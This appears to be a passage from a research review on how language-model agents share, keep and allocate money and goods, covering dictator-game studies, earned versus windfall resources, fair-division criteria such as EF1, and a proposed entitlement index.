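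The requester's messages had much less effect. Requesters raising money for one person usually named someone in their messages, but they collected 19.8% of the money, compared with 22.0% for those raising it for a group. A statistical test ruled out all but a small difference. Transfers were larger when requesters asked for a specific dollar amount, but the causation may partly run the other way, because games last longer when the holder starts giving.

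The holder's first response predicted the final amount well. Agents that usually refused the opening request tended to give away little overall. Holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give away the full $100 in only 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. Nearly half of all games ended with no gift, and 11% ended with the holder giving away everything.

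Training could create or remove a model's habit of refusing to give. Sadab and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 8,000 conversations in which the assistant always did the persuading and almost never had to decline a request. The share it gave away when it held the money rose from 12% to 84%. They then trained a smaller Qwen model on 842 messages in which Grok models had refused to give, and the share that model gave away fell from 95% to 1%.

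The study does not show how generous these agents would be by default, because it did not test a neutral instruction. An agent that gave nothing may have followed the instruction to keep the money more closely than one that gave 43%. Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between holders might shrink under a neutral instruction. Grok 3 Mini often gave away most of the money in *Benevolent Dictators?*, while two later Grok models that were instructed to keep it gave almost none. The change could come from the model, the instruction or the fact that another agent was asking.

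### What people want from an agent that divides money

Whether a large gift is a fault depends partly on what people expect of an agent. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate it was to split £10 in each of the 11 possible whole-pound ways in a dictator game. Some rated splits made by a person, and others rated the same splits made by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer in their group, so the ratings measure what people think others approve of.

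The equal split received the highest average rating in both groups, so people held the model and a person to the same ideal. But they rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when it came from a model. The gap was largest for a gift of £4, at about 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is roughly a third of the distance between two neighboring answers. It was still about 0.20 for an equal split, which suggests that some participants disliked the delegation itself, whatever the amount.

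In a second experiment, 1,505 people in the United States judged how appropriate it was to reject offers in the ultimatum game. They found it just as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to do so, and about as appropriate to reject a low offer from a model as one from a person.

Surprisingly, participants thought it more appropriate to reject an offer of six or more out of ten if a model had made it. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such an offer as unfair to the person the model represents. If so, the very large offers that some models made in the other experiments would be a fault in an agent spending a user's money.

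These are opinions about hypothetical cases, and people may act differently when their own money is at stake. As Niszczota and Antoniou note, a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues found that people were less likely to reject high offers from an AI than from a person, and more likely to reject low ones. Both of Niszczota and Antoniou's samples came from wealthy Western countries.

### Are the models more generous than people?

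Under short, neutral prompts, most of the models that Einwiller and colleagues tested proposed larger gifts than people make on average in dictator games. But when Polachek and colleagues used instructions that pointed out the advantage of a low offer, three of their ten models offered less than people given nearly the same instructions. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in their dictator game, while DeepSeek V3 had stayed close to an even split in the earlier study. The two studies used different models and different prompts, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered more.

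Comparing imaginary gifts with real ones also makes the models look more generous. The villagers in India could lose months of wages by giving too much, while the models had nothing to lose. People gave more in Forsythe and colleagues' dictator game when the money was hypothetical, although their ultimatum offers did not change significantly. A better comparison would give people imaginary money too, or give the agents a budget they need to complete a task.

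Some evidence also suggests that models recognize the game. In one transcript that Polachek and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1 called its task an "ultimatum game", although the prompt never used that name. It then wrote that people often reject low offers and that proposers in many experiments offer around 30 to 40%. Its choice could therefore reflect what it had learned about the literature as well as any tendency of its own. Araujo and Uhlig saw little sign of copying from the literature in their models' written reasons, but they limited most of the models to short answers, which might not mention everything that influenced the offer.

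It is also unclear whether a single average describes any model well, because changes that leave the payoffs the same can still affect how much a model gives. Polachek and colleagues tested ten models, and seven offered more when one added sentence asked for a human response, even though the prompt already began with a similar request. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reason before answering gave more in a dictator game after the researchers induced a sad mood.

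A model's choices can also be far more uniform than people's. *General Social Agents* (2025) used six dictator games in which the dictator chooses between two ways to split money, labeled "Left" and "Right". People's choices were fairly balanced, but a model with no special instructions chose "Right" in nearly every game. Its rate of choosing "Left" differed from the human rate by 42 percentage points on average. The payoffs behind each label changed from game to game, so the pattern might have little to do with generosity.

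A model's own account of its altruism is not a reliable guide to how it behaves. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), 24 models made the altruistic choice 66% of the time on average but overestimated their own altruism by 12 percentage points.

A single-question dictator game may overstate how much a model would leave for others in a longer game. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from separate choices, then used them to predict what the models would do in the final round of several games, when they had no later rounds to consider. In every game, all the models took more for themselves than their earlier choices predicted.

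## Whether AI agents distinguish earned from windfall resources

Most dictator games played by language models don't specify where the money came from. The prompts in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* and *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) give no source for the $100, and Einwiller and colleagues did not vary the source. Sadab and colleagues described the $100 as a lottery win, but they had no second group of agents that had worked for the same amount.

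The obvious way to test for an entitlement effect in LLM agents is to run the same game twice, changing only whether the money is earned or a windfall. Searches of the preprint server arXiv in October 2026 found no experiment that did this. One may exist in a journal or inside a company, but for now the question is open, and the closest evidence comes from studies with other aims.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and 150 people answered the same questions about shares of a pirate treasure. The pirates had simply found the treasure, so none had earned a larger share, and the study left out standards based on merit or need. It therefore did not test whether models treat earned resources differently from windfalls.

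In an older experiment, reported in *Prompting Fairness*, Henry (2024) ran 101 rounds of the dictator game with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave exactly $50 in 56 of the 70 rounds in which it was the allocator. Henry then asked the model to agree or disagree with seven statements. It agreed that the money was "rightfully mine" and that the recipient had not earned it, but disagreed that it deserved the money more, because both players had "an equal right" to it.

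These answers are not very consistent with each other, and they are now mainly of historical interest. The model had not earned the money either, so they can't show what effect earning it would have had. The model also denied that a recipient's wealth had affected its gifts, although it had given millionaires noticeably less.

### A windfall in a simulated town

The largest experiment with a windfall is a simulation of a town with 100 agents. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, modeled the town on the Lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal. The agents had wallets and bank accounts, and the software tracked every rupee. They worked shifts for wages and bought food, and some owned businesses.

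In one version, the researchers chose 20 agents at random after one simulated day and paid each 5,000 Nepalese rupees (NPR) from a government account. They ran this version nine times, for two simulated weeks each, with the model Qwen3.8-27B making all the decisions.

Regmi and colleagues estimated in two ways how much of the grant the 20 recipients spent. The change in their wealth, compared with that of the other 80 agents, implies that they spent 3.3% and still held 96.7% at the end. Purchase records show that after the grant, recipients spent an average of NPR 2,096 and the others NPR 1,896, a difference equal to 4% of the grant. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero. Human households typically spend 20 to 50% of a windfall, according to the economic research that Regmi and colleagues cite.

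This result is about spending and is weak evidence about sharing. The agents could pay one another, and gifts to the other 80 would have narrowed the wealth gap, so the 20 probably gave little away. But nobody asked them to share, and an agent in need would have had trouble asking. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the researchers had capped the number of conversations an agent could be in.

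The town also had no comparison group that received the same amount as earnings. Such a test would pay another 20 agents a bonus of NPR 5,000 for finished work and check whether they kept as much of it. Without that comparison, researchers cannot rule out that the agents were reluctant to spend money from any source.

Another result looks like a failure to share a windfall. When Regmi and colleagues raised the rate of tourist arrivals twelvefold, the revenue of the town's businesses grew by a factor of 4.62, but the wages paid to agents rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%. The owners kept nearly all the gains, though they had done nothing to attract the tourists.

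The owners also changed the prices of only about 0.3% of 3,981 menu items. Agents used the price-setting tool about 18 times in a run, out of some 28,000 tool calls, so they may seldom have considered such decisions at all. The owners' behavior therefore does not show that they felt entitled to the money. Regmi and colleagues suggest that reminding owners that they could raise wages might change the result, but they did not test this.

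When the researchers replaced Qwen with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and kept everything else the same, every outcome they measured changed. Median wealth fell by 22.9%, the Gini coefficient rose by 5.8%, and 62% more agents moved from one fifth of the wealth ranking to another. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect, but with only six pairs of runs, the experiment could have missed a modest one.

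Regmi and colleagues did not repeat the grant with gpt-oss-20b, so the 96.7% figure applies to Qwen3.8-27B in this town and may not hold for other agents. Two weeks may also be too short. In runs without a grant, the correlation between the agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964 after two weeks but 0.832 after twelve, so money that stays with the same agents at first may change hands later.

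### Five dollars on a card

In *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues sent eleven agents the details of a prepaid card with $5 of real money on it and invited them to spend it on anything they liked online. Seven refused and one stalled. The other three donated the money to the Wikimedia Foundation, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Doctors Without Borders. The paper is partly a joke, written for the humorous conference SIGBOVIK, and each setup had only one trial.

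Most of the refusals are weak evidence about attitudes to windfalls, because several agents objected to the card itself. GPT-5.1 advised the researchers to freeze it, and MiniMax 2.5 concluded that it was stolen or made up. Claude Opus 4.6 came closer to rejecting the gift itself, writing that it had no personal desires and no use for purchases. But it was running in a folder that contained a draft of the paper, and it guessed that it was part of an experiment.

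The donations are also hard to interpret as generosity. The prompt asked the agents to spend the money, so they could not keep it, as the dictator in a dictator game can. One agent may have been choosing on its user's behalf. When ChatGPT's browser agent had access to its memory of a user who worked in computer security, it chose the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and explained that the cause suited the user's field. Without that memory, it chose Doctors Without Borders.

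The $5 may not have been a windfall. The message thanked each agent for "your help in our work", which makes the card look more like a tip. A cleaner test would offer some agents the card for no reason and others the same card as agreed payment for a task. This comparison could show whether agents that refuse a gift would accept a wage, provided that the card no longer looked like fraud.

### Work, need and blame

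Zhang and Shang (2026, *AI Agent Economics*) simulated worlds in which agents had to work to keep running. Each world had six agents, which ran on GPT or DeepSeek models and started with 38 units of energy. An agent lost 3 units a day, plus a little for each call to its model, and stopped for good when its energy reached zero. It could gain 14, 22 or 34 units by solving a cybersecurity puzzle, and a program checked the solution. Zhang and Shang also ran one world without puzzles, where agents drew on a public supply.

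In the world without work, no agent gave energy to another. In the 12 main worlds with work, agents made 86 transfers, including 18 loans, for a total of 135 units. This seems to be the opposite of the human pattern, since agents shared only where they had earned something.

The lack of transfers in the world without work has better explanations than a distinction between earned and windfall energy. That world was a single run, and two of the 12 worlds with work had no transfers either. Its agents stopped because they had used up a separate quota of model calls while they still had energy, so a gift of energy would not have kept any of them running. In the worlds with work, 34 of the transfers went to agents that had too little energy for the next daily charge, and 32 of those transfers gave the recipient enough. Each agent also kept its starting energy and its earnings in one balance, so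 it is impossible to tell which it gave away.

Another comparison suggests that the recipient's need mattered more than the source of the energy. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents earn and transfer energy as before, but running out no longer had any effect. The agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four matching worlds where it still did. They still worked for their energy, so its source can't explain the difference.

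When models divide money among other people, the closest evidence is about whether recipients are to blame for their need. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 models to divide $10,000 among people who needed help with rent, medical bills or education. On average, the models gave $469 more to people whose trouble had an outside cause, such as a layoff, than to people who had brought it on themselves, such as by quitting a job. When requests differed only in their cause, the typical model split the money equally just 3% of the time.

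Lukk's result shows that models, which tend to split money evenly, can divide it unevenly when the parties' histories differ. It doesn't show that models respect earnings, because being blameless for needing money is a different reason to receive it than having produced it. Lukk also didn't have a human group divide the same sums for comparison.

### What earning could mean for a model

Experimenters often have people earn money through tedious tasks so that earning it takes time and effort. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks, including adding three numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table, to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They promised the models $0.50 per correct answer in one prompt and told them there was no payment in another.

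The models got 68.6% of the answers right with the promise and 68.1% without it, a difference well within chance. When the prompt also told the models they were human participants, they scored 68.6% either way.

Belotti and colleagues conclude that models can't adjust their effort and always work at their maximum. Accuracy alone can't establish that. Some models can write more or less reasoning before they answer, and extra reasoning may not improve the score on a task that is very easy or nearly impossible. The models got every addition problem right, for example, but only 25% of the sudoku puzzles. The promised pay was also imaginary, so the safest conclusion is that promising imaginary pay did not improve the models' answers.

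Without evidence that work takes effort or sacrifice from a model, the case that it has earned something has to rest on what it produced. If an agent solves a puzzle and the rules award 34 units for the solution, those units exist because of its work. The agent has earned them by the standard of contribution, though the case is much weaker under a standard that rewards effort or sacrifice.

The developer that trained the model and the user or company that pays for its computing may also have a claim to an agent's earnings. The computing cost can be small, though. In Belotti and colleagues' tests, 20 attempts at a task cost less than $0.40 on average, even with the most expensive model. An agent that keeps "its" earnings may be keeping them for its user, so an experimenter needs to specify whose account the money goes into.

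Where a model's money came from may affect what the model does with it. *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) reports that some models playing simulated slot machines treated their winnings as separate from their original stake and made riskier bets with them. In people, this is known as the house-money effect. The effect concerns risk, and a model that gambles freely with its winnings might still refuse to share them.

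Agents can also keep track of who contributed to a result. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 800 agents with 764 people in a foraging game for pairs. Each partner chose one of nine locations, and the more rewarding locations carried a greater risk of a predator attack. The pair went to the midpoint between their choices and shared the gain or loss equally. Each partner then rated its own responsibility for the outcome from 0 to 1.

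People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 on average. The agents showed a smaller gap of 0.031. They chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of their answers, which resembles the even splits in dictator games.

| Partner | Credit claimed after a success | Blame accepted after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious person | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| More cautious agent | 0.43 | 0.43 |
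| Bolder person | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Bolder agent | 0.66 | 0.57 |

However, these agents linked credit to contribution about as strongly as people did. After a success, an agent raised its own share of the credit by 0.049 for each step by which its choice was bolder than its partner's, and people raised theirs by 0.042. All the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, with prompts that made them cautious, neutral or bold, and other models may behave differently.

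An agent that gives itself credit would not necessarily take a larger share of the money. The rules of the foraging game split the reward equally, so no agent could act on its view of who deserved more. A simple extension would let one partner divide the reward after the ratings.

Whether agents respect what others have earned is a separate question. *Diagon* (2026) simulates a labor market in which agents bid for one another's tasks. It measures the share of completed jobs for which the worker received less than 95% of the winning bid, which could help answer this question. But underpaying a worker also breaks an agreement, so a low share might reflect respect for contracts more than respect for earnings.

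### A test that changes only the source

A clean test needs to vary both where the resources came from and who divides them. Suppose agents A and B have 100 credits between them, which are a windfall, earned by A, or earned by B. In the stakeholder version, A divides the credits between itself and B. In the spectator version, a third agent, C, divides them between A and B and keeps nothing.

Apart from these differences, the instructions should be the same. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) has a useful model for the two roles. In one task, an agent splits ten points between two others and receives nothing. The other task is identical except that the agent can also keep points for itself.

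If only the agents in the earned group do a task, the earned and windfall groups differ in what they have just done as well as in how they got the money. A better design gives every agent the same task, then pays some according to their scores and others at random. The experimenter matches the amounts so that both groups have the same sums to divide and differ only in whether their work determined their payment.

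The agent should do the work, because a prompt that merely says it earned 100 credits tests only how it responds to that claim. The task should be hard enough for scores to vary. Transcribing distorted text, which Belotti and colleagues' models did correctly 77% of the time, would suit many models better than addition. The instructions should avoid the word "earned", since it suggests who ought to keep the money. Oxoby and Spraggon's instructions avoided it.

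The credits also need to affect what the agents can do, for instance by paying for computing that both need to finish their jobs, because Zhang and Shang's agents almost stopped making transfers when energy no longer mattered.

The experimenter could also vary the role of luck by degrees. Preuss and colleagues represent this role with a number that is 0 when performance decides who gets the money and 1 when chance does. If an agent gives away steadily more as the number rises, it is probably responding to the source of the money. A sudden jump when a particular word appears in the prompt would be weaker evidence of this.

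### The entitlement index

A single number can summarize the result for agents that divide money they could keep:

Entitlement index = share given from a windfall − share given from own earnings

In a hypothetical example, an agent gives away 50% of a windfall and 20% of its own earnings. Its index is the difference, 30 percentage points. An agent that gives away the same share of both scores 0, whether that share is half, 80% or nothing. Because the index measures only whether the source of the money matters, it is best reported with the two shares. A negative index would mean that the agent gives away a larger share of its earnings than of a windfall.

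The index also separates a sense of entitlement from plain selfishness, up to a point. In Cappelen and colleagues' model, people keep what they think is fair plus a fixed fraction of the total, which we can call k. Let f be the share that the agent thinks an earner should keep, and suppose that it considers half of a windfall fair. It then gives 0.5 − k from a windfall and 1 − f − k from its earnings. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

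Entitlement index = (0.5 − k) − (1 − f − k) = f − 0.5

The selfish part, k, cancels out of the index. If f is 0.7 and k is 0.13, the agent gives 37% of a windfall and 17% of its earnings, so the index is 20 points. A more selfish agent with the same f and a k of 0.2 gives 30% and 10%, and its index is also 20 points.

This stops working when the agent's giving reaches zero. If its fairness norm lets an earner keep everything, f is 1, and with a k of 0.13 the formula predicts that it gives −13% of its earnings. Giving can't fall below zero, so the index is 37 instead of 50. For the same reason, an agent that gives only 10% of a windfall can never score above 10, however strongly its norm favors earners.

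The spectator version avoids this problem, because C's choice reveals f directly. Comparing the two roles also shows whether an agent holds itself to the rule it applies to others. Here is an invented set of results:

| Source of the credits | B's share when A divides | B's share when C divides |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall | 50% | 50% |
| A earned them | 20% | 35% |
| B earned them | 60% | 65% |

A's index is 30 points, and the same calculation for C, using B's share, gives 15. If both agents run on the same model, about half of the effect is a rule that the model also applies to strangers, and the other half appears only when the agent itself benefits. The last row is consistent with this. When B earned the credits, C raised B's share by 15 points, but A raised it by only 10.

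The spectator, C, should also treat A and B alike. It gave the agent that did not earn the credits 35% in both cases, which is consistent with this. If C had favored whichever agent the prompt listed second, the two figures would differ, and the experimenter would know to vary the order.

The index also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. If gifts have a standard deviation of 20 points and there are 100 independent runs for each source, the standard error of the index is √(20²/100 + 20²/100), or about 2.8 points. An index of 30 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24 to 36. That interval applies to only one prompt, so it is safer to calculate the index separately for many wordings and see how much it varies.

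### Ruling out imitation

Even a large and precise index would not prove that a model thinks earners deserve more, because the model may have learned from published experiments on earned money. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) cites one from 2018 whose title begins "From windfall sharing to property ownership". A prompt with a quiz, a payment and a stranger resembles these experiments, and a model that continues the familiar pattern will give little. It would produce the same 50% and 20% as an agent that thought earners deserve more.

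Some prompts encourage the model to imitate people, such as one in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* that begins by asking it to "act as a human decision maker". An index of zero could also result from imitation, if the model is repeating the familiar even split.

One precaution is to use situations that the model has not seen. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) does this for choices between gambles, using new scenarios with three options instead of the classic two. A second version reduces each choice to mathematics. New scenarios would work just as well for studying earned money, but the mathematical version would not, because a sum of 100 alone doesn't include whether anyone worked for it.

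A test could record the source of an agent's credits only in a work log. The agent would complete jobs over many steps, earning some credits and getting others by chance. Much later, it would decide how much of its budget to give to another agent. If it still gave away less of what it had earned than of what it got by chance, it would be less likely to be copying a known experiment, though it could still be following a more general habit learned from human writing.

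Human mistakes offer another way to tell the explanations apart. In an earlier experiment, Preuss and colleagues found that spectators underestimate how much a small head start affects who wins. An agent that imitates people should make the same error, but one that rewards performance and calculates the odds correctly should give the loser more than people do when the head start is small.

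## How language models allocate among other people

An equal split is easy to find when a model divides money among other people, but harder to define when the resource consists of indivisible objects that the recipients value differently. Much of the research on models as spectators uses problems of the second kind.

### Four criteria for objects that cannot be split

Suppose A and B inherit a laptop, a phone and a pair of headphones. Each person divides 100 points among the objects to show how much they want each one.

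| | Laptop | Phone | Headphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| B | 55 | 30 | 15 |

A division is envy-free if nobody values another person's bundle more than their own. It is proportional if each of n people gets at least 1/n of the value they place on all the objects, which is 50 points here. No way of handing out these three objects meets either criterion, because whoever doesn't get the laptop gets less than half (at most 40 points for A or 45 for B) and envies the other.

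The maximin share is a weaker standard. It is the value a person could guarantee themselves by dividing the objects into n bundles and taking the worst one. A's best plan is to put the laptop in one bundle and everything else in the other, so A's maximin share is 40. B's is 45 by the same method. Giving A the laptop and B the rest gives each of them at least their maximin share.

A division is "envy-free up to one good", or EF1, if removing a single object from another person's bundle would end any envy of that person. If A gets the laptop and the headphones, B values A's bundle at 70 points and their own at 30. Without the laptop, A's bundle is worth only 15 to B, so the division satisfies EF1 even though B gets well below a maximin share. Giving A all three objects fails EF1 because B would still envy A if the laptop were removed from A's bundle.

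*Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models* (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah, 2026) explains that an EF1 division always exists, and that people can reach one by taking turns picking their favorite remaining object. With three or more people, there may be no division that gives everyone a maximin share.

### Finding a fair division and recognizing one

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) compares human answers to ten small problems from a 2007 questionnaire with those of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Hosseini and Khanna asked each model for the fairest allocation 100 times per problem.

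The people in the questionnaire often favored equitability, which means that each person gets the same value, as measured by their own valuations. This can be wasteful. In an example from the paper, person A values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and person B values them at 35, 40 and 25. They can get the same positive value only if A gets the third good, B gets the first, and the second is thrown away, which leaves each with 35. The division with the highest total value gives A 80 and B 40.

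In a problem with exactly one perfectly equal division, people proposed it in 32.6% of their answers. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. The models more often proposed divisions that were envy-free or in which no one could be made better off without making someone else worse off.

In another problem, three people divide three goods and 5 units of money. The first person values the goods at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. If they take the first, second and third goods respectively, they value their own shares at 45, 40 and 45. Giving the money to the second person makes all three values equal, but the third person still envies the first, whose good is worth 50 to them. Giving it to the third person removes the envy but leaves the second with the least.

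| Who gets the money | Final values | People | GPT-4o | Gemini | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second person | 45, 45, 45 | 55.1% | 8% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Third person | 45, 40, 50 | 12.7% | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o did better on a second set of problems that involved money, where it often found the one division that was equal, envy-free and highest in total value, while the other models rarely did. In one of these problems, the recipients all valued the goods identically but already had goods of unequal value. Every model except GPT-4o split the money evenly, which left the recipients unequal.

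The results changed when Hosseini and Khanna gave the models four or five ready-made divisions to choose from. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time on each of five problems, and Claude picked it more than 70% of the time on four of the five. Gemini and Llama picked it less than 2% of the time. Gemini usually chose the division with the highest total.

GPT-4o and Claude therefore seem to have had more trouble finding an equal division than recognizing one as fair. In their written explanations, the models often handed out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, a method that raises the total value but seldom produces equality. They also made mistakes comparing numbers. Telling the models that they cared about minimizing inequality helped little, and even GPT-4o then reached an equal division only about 17% of the time. Gemini and Llama passed over the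 equal division when it was among the options offered, so difficulty in finding it can't explain their choices.

Hosseini and Khanna also made the decision-maker one of the recipients. This changed the models' answers but did not significantly change what people proposed. In some versions the models favored themselves, and in others they gave up value to benefit someone else.

### Fairness and total value

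Cookson and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on tens of thousands of randomly generated problems. A typical problem had five people and 15 objects, and the prompt asked for a "fair" allocation without defining the word.

They scored each division in two ways. The EF1 score is based on the person with the strongest complaint. A score of 35% means that this person's bundle was worth only 35% as much to them as someone else's bundle without its best object. The welfare score is the total value as a percentage of the highest possible total.

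| Allocator | EF1 score | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Maximum Nash welfare | 100% | 86% |

The last row shows a standard algorithm that maximizes the product of everyone's values rather than their sum. Its total value was 6 to 8 percentage points lower than the models', but it satisfied EF1 every time.

Adding up people's values is also a problem when they use different scales. If A doubled every number in the inheritance example, A's relative preferences would be the same, but giving A everything would now yield the highest total, 200, compared with 165 for giving A the laptop and B the rest. The product rule would still give A the laptop and B the rest, because doubling one person's values doubles every product. In the random problems, some people's values added up to much more than others', and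 as these differences grew, the models' EF1 scores fell quickly while their welfare scores stayed high.

The models earned better EF1 scores on 4,835 real problems from Spliddit.org, a website for dividing goods, where every user has 1,000 points to distribute among the goods. Having equal totals does not fully explain the improvement, because the models also did better on these problems than on random problems with equal totals. Results were much the same whether the models divided heirlooms among siblings, machines among corporate teams, or unnamed objects among unnamed people.

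The wording of the goal mattered more. When Cookson and colleagues defined EF1 in the prompt and called it a fairness criterion, EF1 scores were higher but still fell as the totals diverged. When the prompt instead stated the same condition as a mathematical puzzle, without mentioning fairness or allocating goods, GPT-4o and Gemini kept their EF1 scores steady as the totals diverged, while Claude still favored total value. The researchers recommend giving a model a mathematical objective and leaving out the word "fairness", but their results support this for only two of the three models.

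These experiments may understate what the models could do, because the prompt told them to reply with only the allocation. Giving each object to whoever values it most takes one comparison per object, but balancing the bundles requires keeping a running total for each person. Claude and Gemini reached higher total values when the prompt listed everyone's values object by object, which makes the comparison easier. However, GPT-4o and Gemini balanced the bundles better in the puzzle version, where they also couldn't write out their reasoning, so that restriction can't account for all of the difference.

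### Judging and trading a share

Han and colleagues asked people and models to judge fairness as recipients. In their pirate-treasure questions, ten items were divided among four pirates, and each participant judged its own share. In one question, the ten items were worth a total of $236 to the participant, who received a trophy and a jacket worth $73. The share was proportional because it was worth more than $59, a quarter of the total.

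People and models ranked the criteria in much the same order, with envy-freeness at the top. But people accepted shares that met only a weaker criterion, such as EF1 or the maximin share, about half the time. Most models accepted them far less often, and the models with the most advanced reasoning almost never did.

Seeing what the other pirates received also affected some models more than people, and in the opposite direction. For comparable divisions, people accepted their share 80% of the time when the others' shares were hidden and 86% when they were visible. Acceptance fell from 33% to 19% for GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in the study, and from 34% to 19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

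In another version, participants could swap bundles with another pirate and knew how much that pirate valued both. When they could make a swap that left neither side worse off, every model did so more than 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. A substantial share of people made swaps that helped the other pirate but left themselves worse off. Most of the models never did, and Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely than people to make swaps that benefited only themselves.

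Han and colleagues see the sacrifices people made as consistent with concern for others. Some could also be mistakes, since participants had to compare several bundles of items with different values. Models may make fewer such mistakes.

The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4 suggests that the question largely determined which standard they used. When shown only their own share and asked whether it was acceptable, they mostly checked whether it was worth a quarter of the total. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free. A designer may therefore choose a fairness criterion without realizing it, just by how they phrase the question.

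Insisting on a high standard of fairness prevents agreement when no division can meet it. If A and B each sent an agent that insisted on an envy-free division of the laptop, phone and headphones, at least one of them would reject each proposal.

### When the resource is work

In the problems so far, an object's value to a person doesn't depend on who gets the other objects. When models allocate work, their choice of who does it also affects how much gets done. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models act as the mayor of a small town and hand out jobs to 12 residents. The residents were smaller language models, and the jobs were research questions and math problems. Residents received a commission for every job, even those they failed, so each job counted as a benefit.

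The jobs came in 63 sequences of 50, and the same residents tended to do well throughout a sequence. If a resident failed, the mayor could pass the job to another. Shi and colleagues prompted the mayor to allocate work "fairly and efficiently". After each job, the mayor saw the Gini coefficient of the commissions and the return on investment, which is correct answers divided by computing cost. The overall score is the return multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient. They compared the models with simple rules.

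| Allocator | Gini | Return | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.41 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.52 | 61.7 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (lowest-scoring model) | 0.59 | 44.3 | 18.0 |
| *Choose at random* | 0.18 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| *Choose whoever has had the fewest jobs* | 0.04 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| *Choose among those with the best returns* | 0.75 | 122.2 | 31.2 |

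Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian by default, putting productivity ahead of equality. The models concentrated the work far more than chance would, but they were not very good utilitarians, since none reached 60% of the return of the last rule in the table. GPT-4.1 added about two-thirds of the inequality that separates the most even rule from the most productive one, but gained only about a quarter of the extra return. Random choice scored higher overall than 15 of the 20 models.

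One reason for the low returns is that some models relied heavily on the residents' profiles, which the mayor saw at the start, and less on how the residents performed. For Grok 4, the number of jobs a resident got had a correlation of 0.88 with the profile and only 0.26 with the resident's return. The profiles listed scores on tests for language models, so a mayor could also have inferred that the residents were software and did not need an income.

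Limiting the mayor to one sentence of reasoning raised inequality in eight of nine models. Shi and colleagues interpret this as a stronger utilitarian tendency, but the return rose in only five of the nine, so some models allocated less equally without increasing the return.

They also tried to persuade ten of the models to be fairer. A warning that the mayor risked dismissal and a suggestion that fairness would strengthen the mayor's position each lowered the Gini coefficient by 0.08 on average, but also lowered the average return by 6.3 and 7.3, respectively. Appeals to justice or to the team's shared values had less than half as much effect on inequality. However, only the warning and the suggestion included the words "You must be fair", and this direct order may have caused most of their effect. The comparison therefore does not establish that threats and rewards work better than moral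 arguments.

### Equal pay at the cost of revenue

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) found a strong tendency towards equality in a fairly similar task. In each of 30 periods, a model assigned four jobs of different sizes to four workers with productivities of 1, 7, 13 and 19. A worker's pay depended only on the size of the job, while revenue was that size multiplied by the worker's productivity.

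Suppose the most and least productive workers share two jobs of sizes 100 and 20. Giving the larger job to the more productive worker brings in 1,920 in revenue, and the reverse brings in 480. The jobs pay 100 and 20 no matter who does them, so the company earns most by always giving the best-paid work to the same people. Equalizing pay over all 30 periods cost about 30% of the highest possible revenue.

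Fish and colleagues gave the models two conflicting goals, maximizing revenue and minimizing differences in total pay, without telling them how to weigh the two. They scored the results from 0 for the most equal outcome to 1 for the most efficient. Fifteen of the 16 models scored below 0.35, including GPT-4.1 at 0.00 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.01. The other, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 0.69.

The models could also have pursued the other goal. When the prompt gave only one of the goals, every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for carrying it out, averaged over the two goals. This makes the result easier to interpret than the low returns in the simulated town, where it is hard to tell whether a model was aiming for something else or failed to achieve its aim.

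### Merit or output

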